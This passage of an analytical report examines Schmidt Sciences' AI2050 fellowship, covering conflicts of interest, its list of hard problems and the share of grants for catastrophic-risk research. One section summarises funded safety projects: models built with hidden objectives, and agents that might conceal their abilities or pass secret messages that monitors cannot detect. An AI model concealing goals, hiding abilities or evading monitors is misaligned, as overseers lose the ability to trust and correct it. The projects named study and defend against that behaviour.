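Google could gain from the fellowship because its head of research gets an early look at promising academics, some of whom the company might want to hire. This is probably a small advantage, because Google already meets young researchers through conferences, internships and its own grants, and AI2050 chooses fewer than 30 people a year.

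Google would benefit more if academics came to see AI's dangers mainly as technical faults that good engineers can fix, and less as a reason to restrict large companies. Manyika's list gives this worry limited support, because it includes competition and other subjects that Google might prefer academics to ignore.

Manyika has also had unusual influence over public policy. He was vice chair of the US National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president, and co-chair of the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI. He also sits on a commission at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, according to its page *Commissioner*. A company executive who advises governments on AI and helps choose which academics get money to study it influences much of the debate about that company. None of these roles is improper on its own, and much of his influence presumably comes from being good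 at them.

The co-chairs also have roles at some of the institutions whose staff they fund. Manyika sits on the board of the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre that Schmidt chairs, and on the advisory board of the Stanford institute that Li co-directs. Both men also advise the college of computing at MIT, where 17 of the fellows work. The co-chairs will therefore often know a candidate's colleagues, and perhaps the candidate, though these ties do not show favouritism.

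Platformer's 2026 interview *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong* gives some idea of how Manyika sees the conflict. He argued that AI will change many more jobs than it destroys, and offered to bet against anyone who predicts that it will wipe out half of all jobs within two years. The interviewer, Casey Newton, asked how he could tell when he was thinking as a labour economist and when as a Google executive. Manyika replied that he heard both voices, but that the second was "less the SVP at Google" than the computer scientist excited by the technology.

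That may be sincere, but people are poor judges of their own biases, which is why conflict-of-interest rules are based on a person's position rather than their motives. A study Manyika co-wrote at the consulting firm McKinsey almost a decade ago is better evidence. It reached roughly the same conclusion about jobs, so his Google salary did not create his optimism. The salary might make him slower to change his mind, though, now that AI can do far more than it could then.

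The usual defence of Manyika's role is that it is public and that AI2050 needs industry expertise. AI2050's website gives his Google job in the first line of his biography. Companies build most of the leading AI systems, and a programme run entirely by academics might choose problems that industry has already solved. This is a good reason to have someone like Manyika as an adviser, but a weaker reason to give him a vote on every award, if he has one.

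There is no documented case of Manyika favouring a candidate for Google's benefit, or blocking one who might harm the company. AI2050 has supported Percy Liang, whose open language models compete with Google's. But the programme does not publish the names of people it rejects, so outsiders would find it almost impossible to tell if Manyika had blocked someone.

The hardest case would be a proposal to study Google, perhaps its power over online search or the safety of its AI models. Manyika works there. Schmidt spent nearly 20 years at the company, and Grassley's list of Schmidt's reported investments includes it. If Schmidt still owns shares, neither co-chair is independent of Google, so one could not step aside and leave the decision to the other, as would normally be possible, and somebody else would have to decide.

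## Whether the programme's breadth takes attention from catastrophic risk

AI2050 funds research on how to stop AI systems deceiving people, and it also funds an AI historian. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may well question why the programme funds the historian. Unlike the complaints about donors and conflicts of interest, this criticism began in discussions of AI2050 itself.

### The ten hard problems

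Manyika's hard problems list covers, in brief:

1. Overcoming the limits of current AI to make it more powerful, up to artificial general intelligence.
2. Making AI safe, secure and reliable in everyday use.
3. Keeping control of increasingly capable AI and aligning it with human goals.
4. Using AI on great challenges such as disease and climate change.
5. Handling AI's economic effects, including its effects on jobs.
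6. Giving more people and countries access to AI and a part in developing it.
7. Developing and using AI responsibly in different cultures and settings.
8. Managing misuse of AI, and competition between countries and companies.
9. Helping governments, schools and other institutions keep up.
10. Working out what it means to be human once AI does much of the work.

Manyika names catastrophic risks under the third problem, alongside alignment and systems that rewrite themselves. The eighth also matters a great deal here, because it includes both the governance of the most capable systems and races in which developers neglect safety. But the first problem calls for the progress that makes many people worry about the third and eighth.

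Manyika gave catastrophic risk more space in the list after the launch. An online discussion from 2022, *[Link] Eric Schmidt’s new AI2050 Fund*, preserves some of the original wording. The third problem then had four groups of examples, including "race conditions and catastrophic risks". By June 2023 he had added self-improving systems, AI connected to physical equipment, and goals that drift or become corrupted to that problem, and the governance of the most capable systems to the eighth. The list has not changed since.

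The problems on AI2050's list have no weights or budgets. A project on wildfires and a project on losing control of AI both qualify, and the list gives no basis for choosing between them. This breadth leaves decisions about priorities to whoever picks the fellows.

### What the critics claim

The commenters in the 2022 discussion could judge the programme only by its launch announcement and first five senior fellows. They called its remit broad and its grants "very safe and conservative", apparently meaning that the money had gone to established professors. They were glad that some of the money would probably reach safety researchers, but they expected the programme to advance AI's capabilities too and thought it "unclear whether the net result will be positive or negative". They added that Percy Liang's centre at Stanford seemed to take the risks of AI seriously.

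These were brief first impressions, but they raise the serious possibilities that only a small share of the awards goes to catastrophic risk and that the capabilities research adds to the danger. The criticism also depends on an assumption the commenters did not state, that the money or the researchers would otherwise have gone to safety. If they would not have, a broad programme could be a poor way to reduce catastrophic risk without drawing money or researchers away from better ones.

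### How many fellows work on catastrophic risk

The share of awards for work on catastrophic risk is the easiest of these to check, although it depends on which projects are counted. A strict rule includes only projects that target loss of human control, alignment or catastrophic misuse. A loose rule includes any work on safety, security or reliability, even if it deals with everyday failures.

Three of the 2025 projects clearly meet the strict rule, judging by the Schmidt Sciences profiles *Adam Gleave*, *Christian Schroeder de Witt* and *Natasha Jaques*. Gleave, who runs the safety institute FAR.AI, plans to build AI models with hidden objectives and then develop tools to find and remove those objectives. Schroeder de Witt is investigating whether AI agents could conceal their abilities or exchange secret messages in ways that no monitor could detect. Jaques wants to train language models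 that help people without manipulating them, using other models to simulate how people adapt to AI.

Two more projects are borderline. The Schmidt Sciences profile *Weiyan Shi* describes a project on harmful persuasion by AI agents. Such persuasion could contribute to a catastrophe, but the project would also apply to ordinary scams. The profile *Sheila McIlraith* describes an attempt to make AI consider how its actions affect the welfare of others. This sounds a lot like alignment, but Schmidt Sciences labels it capabilities research.

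The loose rule clearly covers Shi and three other fellows. Dawn Song is developing AI that writes code and proves it secure (*Dawn Song*), Surbhi Goel wants to predict when conversational AI will fail (*Surbhi Goel*), and Krishna Pillutla works on privacy. McIlraith is again a borderline case. Surya Ganguli is also borderline, as he is developing theories of how language models work that could make the models more reliable (Stanford University, *Surya Ganguli named AI2050 Senior Fellow*).

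Together, Kohlhaas, ELLIS, Moore and Halpern, and the University of Toronto Department of Computer Science describe ten projects for 2026, five of which meet the loose rule. One is Andrea Bajcsy's work on steering robots. Francis Bach is designing an external system to audit what AI does and judge when it should defer. Sahar Abdelnabi is trying to prevent AI agents from trusting each other too much, and Daniel Fried wants agents to be able to verify each other's commitments. Maksym Andriushchenko is working on measuring AI's capabilities and risks. None of the five clearly meets the strict rule, but all except Fried's are borderline.

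| Cohort and rule | Fellows covered | Clear cases | With borderline cases | Rough value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, strict | 19 of 28 | 3 | 5 | $1.9 million to $3.2 million |
| 2025, loose | 19 of 28 | 7 | 9 | $4.5 million to $5.8 million |
| 2026, strict | 10 of 28 | 0 | 4 | Up to $2.3 million |
| 2026, loose | 10 of 28 | 5 | 5 | $2.9 million |

The numbers are minimums because they don't cover every fellow. The nine missing fellows from 2025 mostly apply AI to other sciences or study subjects such as language and work, so they probably wouldn't add many. The figures for 2026 are much less complete, and that cohort also includes Florian Tramèr, a specialist in the security of AI models, so the true total could easily be higher.

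Each sum is the number of fellows multiplied by the average award, which was about $640,000 in 2025 and $570,000 in 2026. The sums are rough because senior fellows usually get more than early career fellows. Shi, an early career fellow, will receive $500,000, according to Northeastern University's *Shi Named AI2050 Early Career Fellow*. The three clear cases under the strict rule are also early career fellows, so their awards may total closer to $1.5 million than $1.9 million.

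On these figures, between 11 and 18 per cent of the 2025 cohort meets the strict rule, and between 25 and 32 per cent meets the loose one. The critics are therefore right that catastrophic risk gets a small share, though it is roughly the share the list implies. If the programme divided 28 awards evenly among the ten problems, the one about control and alignment would get about three. Anyone who considers human extinction a serious possibility will find it odd to give that problem the same weight as each of the other nine.

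Defenders can point to AI2050's choice of some of the best-known AI safety researchers as evidence that it isn't trying to keep catastrophic risk off the agenda. It chose Stuart Russell in its first year, Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt in 2023, Roger Grosse in 2024 and Gleave in 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, and Steinhardt founded Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI systems.

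But they are only five of 127 fellows, and an award to a safety researcher doesn't always fund only safety research. Schmidt Futures said at the launch that Russell was working on probabilistic programming, which was meant to improve AI's performance as well as make it easier to interpret and provably safe.

### Whether the money would otherwise have gone to safety

To show that AI2050 takes anything away from work on catastrophic risk, a critic has to say what the Schmidts or the fellows would have done without the programme. That work's small share of the programme is not enough to show it.

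Many of the fellows would have done similar research without the fellowship. Alán Aspuru-Guzik is a professor of chemistry. Zongyi Li is using AI to plan controlled burns that prevent larger wildfires, as Schmidt Sciences explains in *Zongyi Li*. Neither seems likely to have switched to alignment if AI2050 had not funded them. The criticism is stronger for young computer scientists, who could plausibly work on either safety or capabilities. If AI2050 offered its early career awards only for safety, some of them would probably choose to work on safety.

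The Schmidts' money is harder to judge, because they could have spent it on almost anything, but they have since funded safety research separately. In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for it through a programme then called AI Safety Science. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists to warn about catastrophic risk, and Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board. In March Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for further projects of up to $500,000 each on the safety of models that use extra computation while answering a question.

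By July 2026 Schmidt Sciences was listing grants from AI Safety Science under Science of Trustworthy AI, its programme that accepts applications. It had evidently renamed AI Safety Science or merged it into a new programme. Safety researchers whom no AI2050 nominator knows can apply there for the Schmidts' money instead.

This is the best reply to the claim that the programme's breadth displaces safety work. The $10 million alone is at least three times the value of the 2025 fellowships that meet the strict rule, even counting the borderline cases. It makes sense to judge a donor's priorities by all of its giving, and a foundation can reasonably run one broad programme and one narrow one.

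However, the $10 million would also shrink under the strict rule. One recipient was Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. FAR.AI's grant is for work on deception and disinformation, only some of which would count as catastrophic. The two programmes also overlap, since Schmidt Sciences lists Song as a recipient of a safety grant and Gleave leads FAR.AI, so adding the budgets together would exaggerate how many safety researchers the Schmidts support. The safety programme's announcement came three years after AI2050's launch. A critic could take that delay as a sign that the fellowships made a dedicated safety programme seem less urgent, but there is no direct evidence of this.

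The value of an award also depends on how much the fellow needs the money. Grosse works on alignment at Anthropic as well as at the University of Toronto, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse*. Schroeder de Witt has raised more than $2.2 million from funders including Schmidt Futures and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risk. If well-known safety researchers can raise money elsewhere, AI2050 adds less by funding them than the size of the awards suggests, but it also does less harm by spending most of its money on other subjects. More awards for safety would do the most good if they went to people whom the specialist funders had missed.

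### What Schmidt thinks about the risk

In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could let one country dominate the rest. They think rivals would probably sabotage that country's project before it succeeded, and that fear of sabotage could discourage reckless attempts, much as nuclear weapons discourage war. They also want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and the United States to make more of its own AI chips.

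This suggests that Schmidt does not ignore catastrophic risk. In its announcement of the safety grants, Schmidt Sciences also quotes him as warning that AI systems may act against "human values and interests". But in the announcement of the 2025 fellows he called AI "underhyped", according to Princeton University's *Tri Dao and Ellen Zhong named AI2050 Fellows by Schmidt Sciences* (2025). A person can consistently believe that AI is both extremely promising and extremely dangerous, and AI2050 looks like a programme that such a person would create.

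Still, the paper makes Hendrycks weaker evidence of the programme's independence. He became a fellow in 2023 and wrote about national policy with his funder less than two years later. He had a reputation and an organisation of his own, and there is no sign that the fellowship bought his agreement. He may even have persuaded his funder to take the danger more seriously.

The worry is that Schmidt may prefer some kinds of safety research to others. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote, combines concern about catastrophe with a plan for keeping the United States competitive, a goal he had promoted for years. A researcher who thinks every country should stop building more powerful AI is just as worried about catastrophe but would suit him much less as a co-author. Counting safety fellows cannot reveal such a preference, but their views on whether AI development should slow down might.

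### Whether the capabilities research adds to the danger

Some fellows are trying to make AI more capable. In the profile *Shirley Ho*, Schmidt Sciences describes a project to combine language models with specialised scientific models as "a critical step toward scientific artificial general intelligence". Tri Dao is working on AI for specialised fields where training data are scarce, and Alex Damian, a 2026 fellow, studies how to train models effectively.

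The argument that capabilities research adds to the danger is that more powerful AI is more dangerous until people know how to control it, and this research brings it closer, leaving less time for research on control. A programme that funds both capabilities and safety research could therefore do more harm than good, even if its safety projects succeed.

It is mostly true that AI2050 is too small to change how soon dangerous systems arrive, but money is a poor measure of what an idea is worth. Before he became a fellow, Dao helped to invent FlashAttention, which runs a central part of language models faster and with less memory. Developers throughout the industry adopted it. If a fellow has another idea as useful, AI2050's rule that research must be public will help every company to use it. Such successes are rare, but so are breakthroughs in safety, and it would be inconsistent to count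 on one while dismissing the other.

It can also be hard to tell the two kinds of research apart. During her doctorate, Jaques worked on techniques for training language models with human feedback. The general method makes models more likely to do what people want, so it counts as alignment research. It also made chatbots much more useful, and therefore more profitable. Song's tools could protect important software from attack, but they would also let companies rely on AI to write more of it. A strict ban on research that makes AI more useful would exclude a lot of safety work.

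Some capabilities are also more worrying than others. A model that improves the design of controlled burns has little to do with humans losing control of AI. General reasoning and cheaper training matter much more, because developers can use them to improve almost any system. The criticism is therefore most convincing when applied to a handful of awards, like those to Ho and Dao, and to the first item on Manyika's list. Schmidt's investments in AI companies make it reasonable to ask why that item is there, but many scientists without such investments also want more capable AI.

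### The case for breadth

AI could do a great deal of good, but it takes research to work out how. If Li's project prevents one severe wildfire, it could save lives and homes worth many times the cost of the fellowship. A programme concerned only with catastrophe would not have funded it. Breadth also protects against error, because nobody knows which problem will matter most in 2050, and a donor who funds work based on only one theory of the danger may pick the wrong one.

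Interdisciplinary work is often hard to fund elsewhere. Arizona State University quotes Hannah Kerner, a 2025 fellow, as saying that the fellowship is one of few that accept scientific risk. Kerner had just won the fellowship, so she is not a neutral source, but her point is plausible. Philip Torr's attempt to create an AI historian, which Schmidt Sciences describes in *Philip Torr*, would puzzle many committees that fund either history or computer science.

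A broad programme may also reduce catastrophic risk in ways that the strict rule misses. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They want to reform institutions so that society can withstand harm from AI, whether or not the technology itself is safe. Schmidt Sciences has funded Narayanan's research, but this doesn't affect the merits of the argument.

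If they are right, research under the ninth problem, on how institutions adapt, could matter as much as alignment. Song's secure software and Shi's tools for recognising AI persuasion would also count as resilience. But this argument supports a programme that deliberately funds resilience, which is not quite what AI2050 does. It doesn't justify an award in chemistry or history, and resilience would not help much if a highly capable system escaped human control altogether.

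Other critics think catastrophic risk already gets too much attention. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They argued that focusing on hypothetical future dangers distracts from harm AI companies already cause, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. They were not writing about AI2050, but if they are right, the programme should move money away from people like Gleave.

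Judging by the 2025 cohort, neither side has much reason to blame the other. Ten of the 19 fellows in the count do not meet even the loose rule, and most of those ten work on science or on making AI more capable. If AI2050 wanted to spend more on catastrophic risk, it could take the money from them without cutting research on privacy or persuasion. In 2025 it could have moved at most about $15 million, spread over three years.
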